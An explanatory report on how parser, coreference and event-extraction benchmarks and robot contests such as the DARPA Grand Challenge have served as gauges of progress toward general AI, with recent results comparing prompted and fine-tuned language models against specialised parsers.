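# Language-processing components and robotics competitions as benchmarks of progress toward artificial general intelligence

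## What do these benchmarks measure, and why did people link them to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, able to learn and do tasks it was not built for. No test measures that breadth directly, so for decades people judged progress by narrower tests, often of two kinds. The first kind scores programs that do a single step of language processing, such as a parser, which finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, or a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text. The second kind is robot competitions. The best known are RoboCup, a yearly robot soccer tournament, and the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency.

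Both kinds of benchmark give results that an outsider can follow from year to year. Whether those results are relevant to general intelligence depends partly on how one defines it, and definitions differ.

### What counts as general

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence start from the range of human abilities. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues set the goal as systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans". They adopted a practical test from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in the field, which required machines to be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard as the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological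 model of human mental abilities, and tested AI systems with the kinds of task that psychologists give to people.

The main dispute is whether general intelligence includes physical ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which uses the same psychological model, concedes that a system could score 95% and still have no motor control, sense of touch or ability to find its way around the real world, but treats this as a choice of scope. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats a similar omission as a defect, and criticises Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for defining AGI by "cognitive tasks" when people also walk and climb. A 2023 review of nine definitions, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), took a middle position, concluding that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required, whereas knowing when to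 ask a human for clarification is. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for the more demanding goal of combining broad understanding with reliable action, enough to solve unfamiliar problems in the physical world about as well as capable humans do.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, because the only agents everybody agrees are intelligent have bodies, and because evolution links the clever behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to our own. These examples show that agents with bodies can become intelligent, but they leave open whether agents without bodies could too. All those animals also eat and sleep, which few people would consider requirements for intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes a similar view, arguing that nobody can understand human intelligence without the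 body, but that a general notion of intelligence should leave room for agents with other bodies or none. It also notes an old prejudice against physical skill, which counts the use of a pen as intelligence but other manual dexterity as "mere" skill.

If physical competence is part of general intelligence, a robot contest tests part of general intelligence directly, and no score on text can make up for a missing score on movement. Otherwise, the contest is at best indirect evidence. Adams and colleagues proposed seven tests that cover both possibilities. In one, a system with no body works through a grade-school reading curriculum. In another, a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted any robot would ever manage.

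### The common task

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed way of scoring. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the idea to one trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, let builders do anything they like with the training set, and rank their systems on the test set. A tagger, for example, is a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. It is trained on text that people have labelled by hand, then tested on more text of the same kind with the labels held back. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, can be as simple as the share of words it labels correctly.

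Language researchers were late to adopt common benchmarks. The report of a December 1988 meeting, the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, described little agreement on training sets, test sets or standards, and noted that groups which did evaluate their systems often compared them only with their own earlier versions. These conditions made it easy to claim success. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall a kind of pyramid scheme in which researchers used each funding proposal to declare the previous one's problems solved and promise something harder. When Church was about to write an early paper on tagging, published in 1988, colleagues advised against it because they considered tagging and the rest of syntax already solved.

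Shared benchmarks for language processing grew out of a loss of government funding. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. Three years later, he criticised speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote, and he complained that researchers built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM researcher who did most to answer Pierce, describes how Jelinek's group compared algorithms on stable training and test data, using automatically computed scores. In 1986, Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, adopted this method and extended it to compare rival laboratories.

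The result was the common-task method. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, sets out how it ran:

1. The organisers consulted researchers, then published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body with no system of its own in the race, wrote the scoring software and released it at the start.
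3. Every team received the same training data, along with a practice test.
4. NIST withheld the real test data until the periodic public evaluation.
5. When the results came out, the teams had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

Much of the progress came from the last step. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops where each team explained what it had changed and how much that had helped, so that the others could copy what worked.

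Some researchers said the testing was like being back in first grade, and some of Pierce's sympathisers still believed that measurement would not rescue a hopeless project. But because the scoring software was public, people who had resented two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Some groups took part without any funding. In Liberman's summary of three decades, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. If errors start at 20% and drop by a tenth every year, they reach about 7% after ten years, and such a regular trend is very easy to extrapolate.

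It is less clear what these benchmarks measure. According to the Max Planck essay, when researchers moved image classifiers from one data set to another, the systems' scores changed but their ranking mostly stayed the same. A classic benchmark is therefore a better guide to which of two systems is stronger than to how good either is at the job. Church and Hestness make a related point about language, crediting their colleague Jack Godfrey with noticing a large gap between performance on academic tests and on the tasks that sponsors cared about.

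### The prize contest

In a prize contest, by contrast, the organisers offer money for reaching a set goal on a set day. For the first Grand Challenge, in 2004, DARPA promised $1 million to a team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. It received 106 applications and chose 15 finalists, but no vehicle got farther than nine miles. That distance would have been a score of 6% on a benchmark and a baseline for the next year, but under the race's rules it was a failure, and some observers thought it made DARPA look foolish.

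Besides having a different pass mark, the contest tests a whole system. A parser's test usually supplies clean written sentences, so the parser never has to cope with a bad microphone or a mumbling speaker. A vehicle in the desert can fail because its sensors misjudge a rock, even if its route planning is good. This makes a contest harder to pass with one excellent component, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, since a finishing time does not show which component was responsible.

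Luck also affects a race result more than a score on a language test. A test set can hold thousands of sentences, so chance successes and failures average out. In a race, each of a few vehicles makes one run, which is weak evidence of how often the same vehicle would finish on another day or another road. Tournaments such as RoboCup are repeated, which helps, but a team's result also depends on which other teams enter.

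### Why people read them as signs of progress

Researchers pictured language understanding as a series of steps from words to grammar to meaning, with a component for each. They reasoned that if every step was necessary, a better parser would be progress on one part of a generally intelligent system, and the parser's score would measure that progress.

Pierce unintentionally gave a stronger reason to link speech recognition to intelligence. In his 1969 letter, he argued that a machine could not type out whatever anyone said to it unless it had the intelligence of a native speaker and an equal knowledge of the language. He meant this as a reason to give up, but it also implies that a speech recogniser this good would have to be intelligent.

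People linked robotics competitions to general intelligence because the competitions required many abilities to work together. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), by Ron Brachman, Dave Gunning and Murray Burke, illustrates this with the example of assembling a wooden desk. A person reads the instructions, recognises the boards and screws, uses tools, notices that a drawer is going in upside down and perhaps asks someone for help. None of these abilities is enough alone, and each keeps drawing on the others. The three conclude that intelligence lies in the coordination, and that putting the best available components into one system does not produce it. All three had managed programmes at DARPA, so they are hardly neutral about the agency's achievements, but their history includes many of its failures.

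Research has alternated between building complete systems and developing their components separately. DARPA's first attempt at a complete system was Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey moved among a few rooms, pushing boxes and switching lights on and off. Around 1970 its builders added a parser that translated simple English commands into logical statements for the robot's planner, so one machine combined language processing and robotics for a while. When told to push a box off a platform, Shakey could plan to roll up a ramp first. A typical plan had six steps. When funding ended in 1972, DARPA stayed interested in the reasoning but dropped the robot hardware. For about a decade, vision, speech, planning and the other components mostly developed separately.

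The second attempt came in the 1980s. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck, made its first cross-country trip guided by sensors in August 1987. Over the following year it reached 5 kilometres an hour and completed about three-quarters of its test runs. DARPA cancelled it in 1988. The Pilot's Associate was a software assistant for fighter pilots. The Lockheed team built five expert systems for it, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and took great care that they could exchange data. When the team connected them, each followed its own strategy, and together they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The engineers had to add a shared representation of plans and goals to make the systems serve one purpose. This is probably the best concrete evidence in this history that integrating components is a separate problem from building them.

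Neither project delivered what DARPA had hoped for, and the agency went back to separate technologies. During these years, Wayne's common tasks, which suited separate subfields very well, spread through speech and language research. In the 2000s DARPA returned to integrated systems with the Grand Challenges for robots and the Personalized Assistant that Learns, an office assistant from which Apple's Siri descends. The assistant's tests borrowed from both traditions. The complete system had to pass a go/no-go examination every year, and the examiners measured how much it had improved after a week of learning on the job.

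DARPA kept alternating between two policies, perfecting components and requiring someone to combine them, and the two families of benchmark correspond fairly closely to these policies. People could read success under either policy as a step toward general intelligence because each addressed something that a general system would plainly need.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, told an interviewer in about 1997 that the field had not come very far toward a truly intelligent machine (Hayes, 2012, *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*). Instead, he said, it had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". He thought researchers had turned too early to practical problems, such as speech recognition and chess, and had left the general principles of learning and reasoning for later.

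Hayes sympathised with this complaint but disputed part of it, using checkers as an example. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing, hoping to find out something about learning itself. Chinook, the program that became champion in 1994, relied on deep search and a stored table of more than 443 billion endgame positions. Judged by games won, Chinook was far better, but it did not serve the aim of understanding learning, which had made Samuel's program interesting. Hayes defended such brute-force methods on the grounds that they had since proved useful well beyond games, while imitating human thought had so far been less fruitful.

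That defence concerns usefulness, whereas Minsky was talking about generality. One sufficiently good speech recogniser would settle the matter by Pierce's reasoning, but by Minsky's, a field could build excellent specialised systems for years without getting any closer to general intelligence. What, then, should we learn about general ability when a parser becomes more accurate or a robot finally crosses the desert?

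## How is parsing accuracy measured, and how good are parsers now?

Researchers score a parser by comparing its output with a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked by hand. The score depends on both whether the parser finds the structure of a sentence and whether it records that structure using the treebank's conventions. For a long time this distinction hardly mattered, because parsers learned both the structures and the conventions from the same treebank. It matters more now that researchers also test large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on a very large scale to predict text, because their training data may include few examples of those conventions.

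### One sentence, two structures

"She saw the man with the telescope" has two readings. Either she was looking through the telescope or the man was carrying it.

A constituency parser divides a sentence into phrases nested inside one another. On both readings, "the man" is a noun phrase and "with the telescope" is a prepositional phrase. If she used the telescope, the prepositional phrase sits directly inside the verb phrase, next to "the man". If the man had it, "the man with the telescope" is itself a noun phrase, which adds a layer of nesting.

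A dependency parser links each word to one other word, its head, and gives the link a grammatical label, rather than grouping words into phrases. In "She saw the man with the telescope", "she" links to "saw" as its subject, "man" links to "saw" as its object, and each "the" links to its noun. "Saw" has no head in the sentence, so it links to an artificial root. In Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme used for well over a hundred languages, "with" links to "telescope", so only the link from "telescope" depends on the reading. It goes to "saw" if she used the telescope and to "man" if he had it.

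### Bracket F1, UAS and LAS

The usual score for constituency parsers is bracket F1, also known as the PARSEVAL measure. The scoring program lists every phrase in the parser's tree and in the treebank's tree, recording where the phrase starts, where it ends and what type it is. A phrase counts as correct only if all of these match. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

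F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the treebank attaches "with the telescope" to the verb, meaning that she used the telescope, but the parser attaches it to "the man". The treebank's tree has six phrases: the whole sentence, "she", the verb phrase, "the man", "with the telescope" and "the telescope". The parser's tree has the same six plus "the man with the telescope". Recall is therefore 6/6, precision is 6/7, and F1 is 12/13, or about 92%.

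For dependencies, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words linked to the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right label. The telescope mistake misplaces one link out of seven, so the UAS is still 6/7, or 86%, even though the parse is wrong about who has the telescope. Misattaching an unimportant adverb would lower the score just as much.

A parser with high average accuracy per word can still make mistakes in many sentences. If it links 95% of words correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting a whole 20-word sentence right. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misplaced phrase often displaces its neighbours, so the true share of perfect sentences is probably higher.

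### From 88 to 96 on the Wall Street Journal

The standard test for English parsers uses the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank. Researchers train their parsers on about 40,000 sentences and test them on roughly 2,400 others. They have used the same split for decades, so scores from different years are comparable.

In 1997 Michael Collins, in *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*, reported 88.1% precision and 87.5% recall, an F1 of about 87.8. The simplest statistical parsers learn how often a verb phrase consists of, say, a verb and a noun phrase, and apply the same probabilities to every verb, even though "devour" nearly always takes an object and "sleep" hardly ever does. Collins gave each phrase a head word and let the probabilities depend on it. He also modelled which complements a word requires, and phrases that appear away from their usual place,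 like "what" in "What did she see?". Together these changes gained 2.3 points over his 1996 parser.

Eugene Charniak's *A Maximum-Entropy-Inspired Parser* (2000) scored about 89.5. Its parser based each decision on more of the surrounding tree and used a new method to combine the evidence when examples were scarce.

Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein's 2018 parser does not use a grammar of this kind. It turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects the rest of the sentence, using self-attention, a mechanism central to most LLMs. It then scores every stretch of words as a possible phrase of each type, adds up the scores within each candidate tree, and searches efficiently for the tree with the highest total. Trained on the treebank alone, it scored 93.55. When Kitaev and Klein added word representations that another network had learned from text without grammatical annotation, the score rose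 to 95.13, which removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

Khalil Mrini and colleagues reached 96.38 in *Rethinking Self-Attention* (2020), using a newer pretrained network and an attention layer whose parts each correspond to a grammatical label. The error fell from about 12% in 1997 to under 4% in 2020, or by roughly 5% a year, which is the kind of steady proportional decline that Liberman described for common tasks.

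The best score has hardly changed since then. In *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023), a comparison they later extended to newer models, Bai, Wu and colleagues list a specialised parser, SAPar, at the top with 96.40. Researchers now also use Kitaev and Klein's parser as a tool in other work. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses it to annotate the training text for a set of small language models that build a tree as they predict each word. The best group of these models averaged 92.3 on the Penn Treebank, well above Charniak's parser, without training directly on the hand-drawn trees.

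### How far people agree

The scores may have levelled off because they are close to the highest a parser can reach. If two trained annotators working separately mark different structures for the same sentence, no parser can match both.

*AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) presents treebanks for nine African languages and reports agreement between annotators for four of them. When one annotator's analyses were scored against the other's, as a parser's output is scored against a treebank, the LAS was 94.7 for Runyankore, 86.1 for Efik, 79.8 for Yorùbá and 76.0 for Kinyarwanda. Annotators agreed more often about heads than about labels. For Yorùbá, with a sample of only 110 sentences, the UAS was almost ten points above the LAS.

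Agreement between annotators is only a rough upper limit on a parser's score. Stanza, a supervised parser (one trained on a treebank), scored 79.0 on Kinyarwanda, three points above the annotators' agreement with each other. It could do so because the annotators discussed their disagreements and settled on one final version, which gave the parser a more consistent target. On Efik, Stanza scored 58.3, almost 28 points below the human figure, so annotator disagreement cannot explain most of its errors there.

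Figures for annotation quality can also be inflated. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues, 2026) reports a LAS of 99.5 between the first annotator's work and the version that reviewers approved. But the reviewers were correcting finished trees. Two people annotating the same sentences independently would probably differ more, since reviewers can easily accept a reasonable analysis that they would not have chosen themselves.

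Some sentences may have no single correct parse. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) found that most of the Chinese errors they examined came from sentences with several independent clauses. Chinese often sets such clauses side by side with little to mark how they relate, and the researchers concluded that an output that differed from the treebank was not necessarily wrong.

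### Away from the newspaper

Parsers are considerably less accurate on other kinds of writing than on newspaper text. In *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Kitaev and Klein's parser, which was trained on newspaper text, on five other kinds of text. It scored 92.1 on law, 86.9 on forum posts, 86.3 on literature, 86.1 on dialogue and 84.3 on reviews. The average of 87.1 is slightly below what Collins achieved on newspaper text in 1997. The parser may have done best on law because legal text, like newspaper text, is formal and edited.

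Guo and colleagues say parsing across domains is unsolved, and their method helps only a little. They took parse trees for sentences from the target domain, removed all but a few keywords, and had GPT-4 fill the gaps. This produced 10,000 new sentences with trees already attached, and training on them raised the average score to 88.5.

Changing the text can also change how the parsers rank. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open LLM, further on the Penn Treebank and compared it with other parsers. It beat Kitaev and Klein's parser on the newspaper by 96.0 to 95.7, but lost by 82.8 to 87.2 on the other five kinds of text. SAPar, which scored highest on the newspaper, also fell behind Kitaev and Klein's parser on the other texts. The image classifiers in the Max Planck essay mostly kept their ranking when the data changed, but these parsers did not, perhaps because less than a point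 separated them on the newspaper.

Accuracy also drops when a parser is trained on one variety of a language and tested on another. Abo Mokh and colleagues tested parsers on the same travel sentences in standard Arabic and in the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis. A parser trained only on the standard sentences scored 83.2 LAS on standard Arabic and 67.4 on the dialects.

### Prompting a language model to parse

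An LLM can attempt to parse a sentence without any training for the task. The researcher gives it the sentence, a description of the format, and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model writes out the structure as text.

Early results on the Penn Treebank were poor. GPT-4 scored about 73 F1 in tests by Bai and colleagues, with or without examples, and the small open model LLaMA-7B scored zero without them. Many outputs were not usable trees. Without examples, about 42% of Qwen2.5-72B's trees were invalid, with unmatched brackets, missing words or several words in place of one. The model's F1 was 58.0 overall but 72.6 on the valid trees. Some models also altered the sentence, for example by changing "84" to "81".

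Newer work mostly tests dependencies, which an LLM can write as a table with one row per word. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026) tests two open-weight models on English web text. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) compares open and proprietary models on standard and classical Arabic. Abo Mokh et al. and Buzaaba et al. also ran LLMs on their new treebanks. In all four sets of results below, the LLMs received sentences already split into words, along with three to ten worked examples.

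| Test | Best open-weight LLM (LAS) | Best proprietary LLM (LAS) | Best supervised parser (LAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web text (Afridi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B, 73.2 | none tested | Stanza, 88.0 |
| Standard and classical Arabic (Adel and colleagues) | Qwen3-Next-80B, 73.8 | Gemini 3 Flash, 88.2 | CamelParser2.1, 89.3 |
| Five Arabic dialects and standard Arabic (Abo Mokh and colleagues) | Fanar-2, 71.4 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 85.7 | parser trained on five treebanks, 87.5 |
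| Nine African languages (Buzaaba and colleagues) | Gemma-3-27B, 35.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59.2 | Stanza, 77.5 |

The English gap of about 15 points does not represent LLMs in general. That test covered only two models, Qwen2.5-72B, which dates from 2024, and gpt-oss-120b, which scored 72.4 with its reasoning switched off. In both Arabic tests, the best open model also finished about 14 points behind the best proprietary one, a version of Gemini, which came within two points of the best supervised parser. In the test that combined five dialects with standard Arabic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.9, not far behind Gemini. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what prompting can now achieve.

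On standard and classical Arabic, Gemini 3 Flash beat the earlier supervised parser, CamelParser2.0, which scored 87.5. CamelParser2.0 lost because it always chose exactly one root, while the Arabic treebank allows an input to have several, for instance when it contains more than one full clause. Of the 1,918 test inputs, 545 had several roots, so CamelParser2.0 could not get these entirely right. Adel and colleagues kept the same trained network but changed the final step to permit several roots. The new version, CamelParser2.1, scored 89.3, ahead of Gemini.

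The LLM, Gemini, was also much slower and more expensive. It took between 1,000 and 8,000 times as long as the specialised Arabic tools, and prompting it on the test sets cost over $200. It still needed a treebank, because for each test sentence the researchers searched the training treebank for the ten most similar sentences and put their trees in the prompt. Over the whole parsing test, this used 67% of the training sentences.

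### Unable to parse, or unfamiliar with the scheme?

A prompted LLM may score low because it cannot work out the structure of sentences, or because it does not follow a particular treebank's way of recording that structure. The telescope sentence shows how much the second problem can lower a score. The African treebanks use a variant of Universal Dependencies in which a preposition is the head of its phrase, so "telescope" links to "with" and "with" links to "saw". A system that picked the right reading but followed ordinary Universal Dependencies would get two of the seven heads wrong, for a UAS of 71%. It would score higher, at 86%, if it followed the right scheme but misread who had the telescope.

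Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, tested the two abilities separately, in experiments from the spring of 2025. GPT-4 chose the right attachment in 19 of 20 ambiguous sentences of the telescope type, while the Stanford Parser, a conventional program, did so in 10. On full dependency parses, however, the related model GPT-4o had a UAS of only 12.4, against 91.3 for the Stanford Parser. GPT-4 evidently did not need to write out a parse to choose a sensible reading, though this does not settle whether understanding requires an explicit parse. The samples were tiny and the models are now old. Coppola concluded that LLMs cannot produce exact parses directly, which the later Arabic results contradict.

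Worked examples help a great deal, which is consistent with the conventions being a large part of the difficulty. On the development sentences for the Arabic dialects and standard Arabic, ten examples raised Gemini 3.6 Flash from 72.0 to 87.3 LAS, and Fanar-2 from 15.8 to 74.6. Afridi and colleagues got better results from examples with a similar sequence of word classes, such as nouns and verbs, than from examples with a similar meaning. The improvement was larger in LAS than in UAS, so much of it came from better labelling.

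GPT-4's difficulties on the Penn Treebank also fit this explanation. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, found that its trees were often too flat, with several phrases side by side where the treebank nests one inside another. They wrote a program that checked whether each combination of phrase types in GPT-4's tree occurred in the treebank. If one did not, the program found similar combinations that did and prompted GPT-4 to try again with those as a guide. Together with a check for altered words, this raised the F1 from 73.4 to 83.5 without further training. GPT-4 was still about 12 points behind Kitaev and Klein's parser, so unfamiliar conventions may not be the whole explanation.

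The African languages are the hardest case to judge. Buzaaba and colleagues examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro, given no examples, parsed constructions that their scheme treats specially. It never gave the treebank's label for serial verbs, where several verbs form one clause without a conjunction, or for one kind of possessive, but it found the right head for 46% of the serial verbs and 65% of the possessives. It used broader labels instead, such as "modifier" or "object", which suggests that it had not learned the scheme.

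For auxiliary verbs, by contrast, Gemini found the right head only 39% of the time. The treebank for Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) links a string of auxiliaries in a chain, each to the next, but Gemini attached them all at one level. Buzaaba and colleagues interpret this as an error in structure, not just in labels. That is plausible, although ordinary Universal Dependencies also attaches auxiliaries at one level, so the model may partly have been following the more common scheme. Adding five examples to the prompt raised Gemini's overall LAS from 42.4 to 59.2, but raised its accuracy on those possessives only from 0 to 7.5%. The researchers chose the examples at random, so many prompts may not have included the construction.

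### Training a language model on a treebank

An LLM can learn the treebank's conventions if researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on the treebank itself. LLaMA-7B scored zero on the Penn Treebank when Bai and colleagues only prompted it, but reached 95.3 F1 after fine-tuning. Most of that rise must come from the 40,000 training trees, since an earlier network that wrote out trees in the same way had reached 91.2 without first learning from large amounts of text. The remaining four points or so roughly measure how much general exposure to language contributes to parsing.

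In dependency parsing, fine-tuned LLMs have outperformed earlier supervised parsers. Matsuda and colleagues trained several LLMs to label each word's class, then its head, then the type of link between them. On English web text, Google's open model gemma-2-9b reached 94.1 LAS, against 91.5 for the established parser UDPipe 2.0. Stanza's 88.0 is not directly comparable because Afridi and colleagues used different scoring rules. A fine-tuned LLM had the highest LAS in all 17 languages tested. Matsuda and colleagues also looked for evidence that the models had memorised the heads and labels of the English test set and found none.

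The fine-tuning adjusted only 27 million parameters in a model with over 9 billion, so the parser relies heavily on what the model had already learned from ordinary text. This suggests that the low scores from prompting were due in large part to the form of the answer. GPT-4o, which scored a UAS of 12.4 in Coppola's small test, reached 95.2 after fine-tuning.

The gains carried over only partly to languages the model was not fine-tuned on. A single gemma-2-9b fine-tuned on all 17 languages scored 86.3 LAS on Greek and 82.1 on Swedish, but only 55.2 on Hindi and 53.5 on Turkish. Matsuda and colleagues also report that an LLM fine-tuned to parse performs clearly worse on other tasks, which the parsing score does not measure. They think mixing in general training data might prevent this decline.

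## Did machines come to understand language by assembling components?

Researchers usually wanted parses for use in programs that could answer questions about a text or fill a database from news reports. For decades, the standard design for these programs was a pipeline of components, each working on the output of earlier ones, with parsing near the start.

### One sentence through the pipeline

A reader immediately understands the sentence "The plant fired Maria Lopez on Monday because she leaked its plans" to mean that a factory dismissed someone for disclosing secrets. A classical pipeline reaches this interpretation in about seven steps, though the order varies between systems.

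| Step | Input | Output for this sentence | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The words | "plant" and "plans" are nouns, "fired" is a verb | Share of words with the right tag |
| Parsing | Words and tags | "plant" is the subject of "fired", and the "because" clause modifies "fired" | Bracket F1, or UAS and LAS |
| Named-entity recognition | Words and tags | "Maria Lopez" is a person, "Monday" is a date | F1 over names, with boundaries and type both right |
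| Word-sense disambiguation | Words, tags and a list of possible senses | "plant" means a factory, "fired" means dismissed | Share of words with the right sense |
| Semantic role labelling | The parse | For "fired": the plant did it, to Maria Lopez, on Monday | F1 over the roles |
| Coreference resolution | The parse and the names | "she" is Maria Lopez, "its" refers to the plant | CoNLL F1 |
| Event extraction | All of the above | A dismissal, with its employer, employee and date | F1 over the words that signal events, and over the participants |

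Semantic roles can stay the same when the grammar changes. Maria Lopez is the object in "The plant fired Maria Lopez" and the subject in "Maria Lopez was fired by the plant", but in both sentences she is the person who lost her job. CoNLL F1, the coreference score, is the average of three F1 scores, which measure the links between mentions, the grouping of each mention, and the match between whole entities.

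A mistake at one step can cause mistakes in every later step. If the word-sense component labels "fired" as "shot", the event extractor may output an attack with Maria Lopez as the victim. Suppose that each step handles 95% of sentences correctly when its input is correct, and that any mistake ruins the result. Five steps would then process 0.95^5, or about 77%, of sentences correctly, and seven steps would process about 70% correctly. To get 95% of sentences right after five steps, each component would need to be about 99% accurate.

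This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that later steps never correct earlier ones. In practice, components often fail on the same sentences, so the system may process more sentences correctly than the formula predicts. But published scores are usually per word or phrase, and as with parsers, the share of sentences that a component gets entirely right is usually lower.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a reasoning program that had to work out what pronouns referred to in 285 sentences. The program solved 84.2% of them when people prepared its input and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when an automatic parser processed the sentences instead, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

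### Coreference and event extraction in 2026

The best parsers had reached about 96 on newspaper text by 2020, but coreference scores are still much lower. In a 2026 contest covering 27 data sets in 19 languages, the best specialised system, CorPipeEnsemble, scored 77.1 CoNLL F1 (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*). The best LLM entry, a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 fine-tuned for the task, scored 74.3. The gap between the best specialised system and the best LLM was therefore 2.8 points, down from 13 a year earlier.

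Prompting alone did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small proprietary model from 2025, scored 46.2 when given detailed instructions and up to three worked examples for each data set. A baseline whose design the organisers had not changed for four years scored 54.5. No team entered a larger proprietary model, so the result is weak evidence of what the best LLMs of late 2026 could do.

As with parsing, unfamiliar conventions may account for part of the shortfall. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes an earlier study in which prompted models scored poorly on standard benchmarks, although manual inspection suggested that they often resolved references correctly. Faulty annotations can also lower scores. In the 2026 contest, the baseline scored only 6.8 on Latin. The organisers then found that their conversion program had ignored some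 of the annotators' groupings, and after they fixed it, the baseline scored 37 in a preliminary test.

CorPipeEnsemble is specialised, but it is hardly a classical pipeline. It combines seven copies of a large pretrained network, fine-tuned to find mentions and link them directly, with a separate component that supplies omitted pronouns. The entry closest to a classical pipeline, which scored 35.2, used word-class tags to find candidate mentions and linked them using hand-chosen clues such as similar spelling and grammatical dependencies.

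In event extraction, the specialised systems are often LLMs themselves, so asking which kind performs better makes less sense. *EAGER* (2026) describes an LLM fine-tuned to write each event as Python code, then trained further with reinforcement learning. In its experiments, adding the annotation guidelines to the event type definitions also improved the results. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) reports similar gains from guidelines in other projects.

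Training on the task matters more than whether the system is an LLM. In *PVminerLLM* (2026), on the related task of extracting structured information from patients' messages, fine-tuning raised a large Llama model's F1 score for finding relevant passages from about 0.55 to 0.87. Scores can also fall sharply when the test changes. In *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026), a small Llama model reached an F1 of 0.75 at marking expressions that name events, but only 0.46 on a test of generalisation across length and 0.28 on another altered test.

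### Learning to predict text

LLMs learn language differently, without people having to label nouns or draw syntax trees. During training, a program hides a word from the network, which assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and repeats this over billions of words. GPT models predict the next word, while BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills gaps using the words on both sides.

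John Hewitt, then at Stanford, explains in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* why training a network to predict text could teach it grammar. One of his examples is "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A network that connects "was" to "chef" can predict that the chef will stock up and go back to the restaurant, while one that connects it to "store" would predict that the chef will try another shop. Getting the grammar right therefore improves the prediction, and training rewards better predictions.

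The same network can then summarise, translate or answer questions. Someone who wants to know why the plant dismissed Maria Lopez can ask it, and neither the user nor the developer has to specify a parse or a list of word senses. Errors therefore do not compound between separately built components, although an LLM can still make mistakes that affect the rest of its answer.

### Looking for the pipeline inside the network

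Nobody built the pipeline's steps into these networks, but training might have produced something similar. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested this in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* using probes, small classifiers that receive only the network's internal numbers for certain words and must predict a label, such as a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The researchers froze BERT so that training the probes could not change it.

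The larger version of BERT processes a sentence in 24 successive layers. Tenney and colleagues gave the probes access to one more layer at a time to see when they could answer correctly. On average, the order resembled the pipeline, with word classes first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the probes could answer many examples from shallow clues in the early layers, so a task's position partly reflects how many easy examples it contains.

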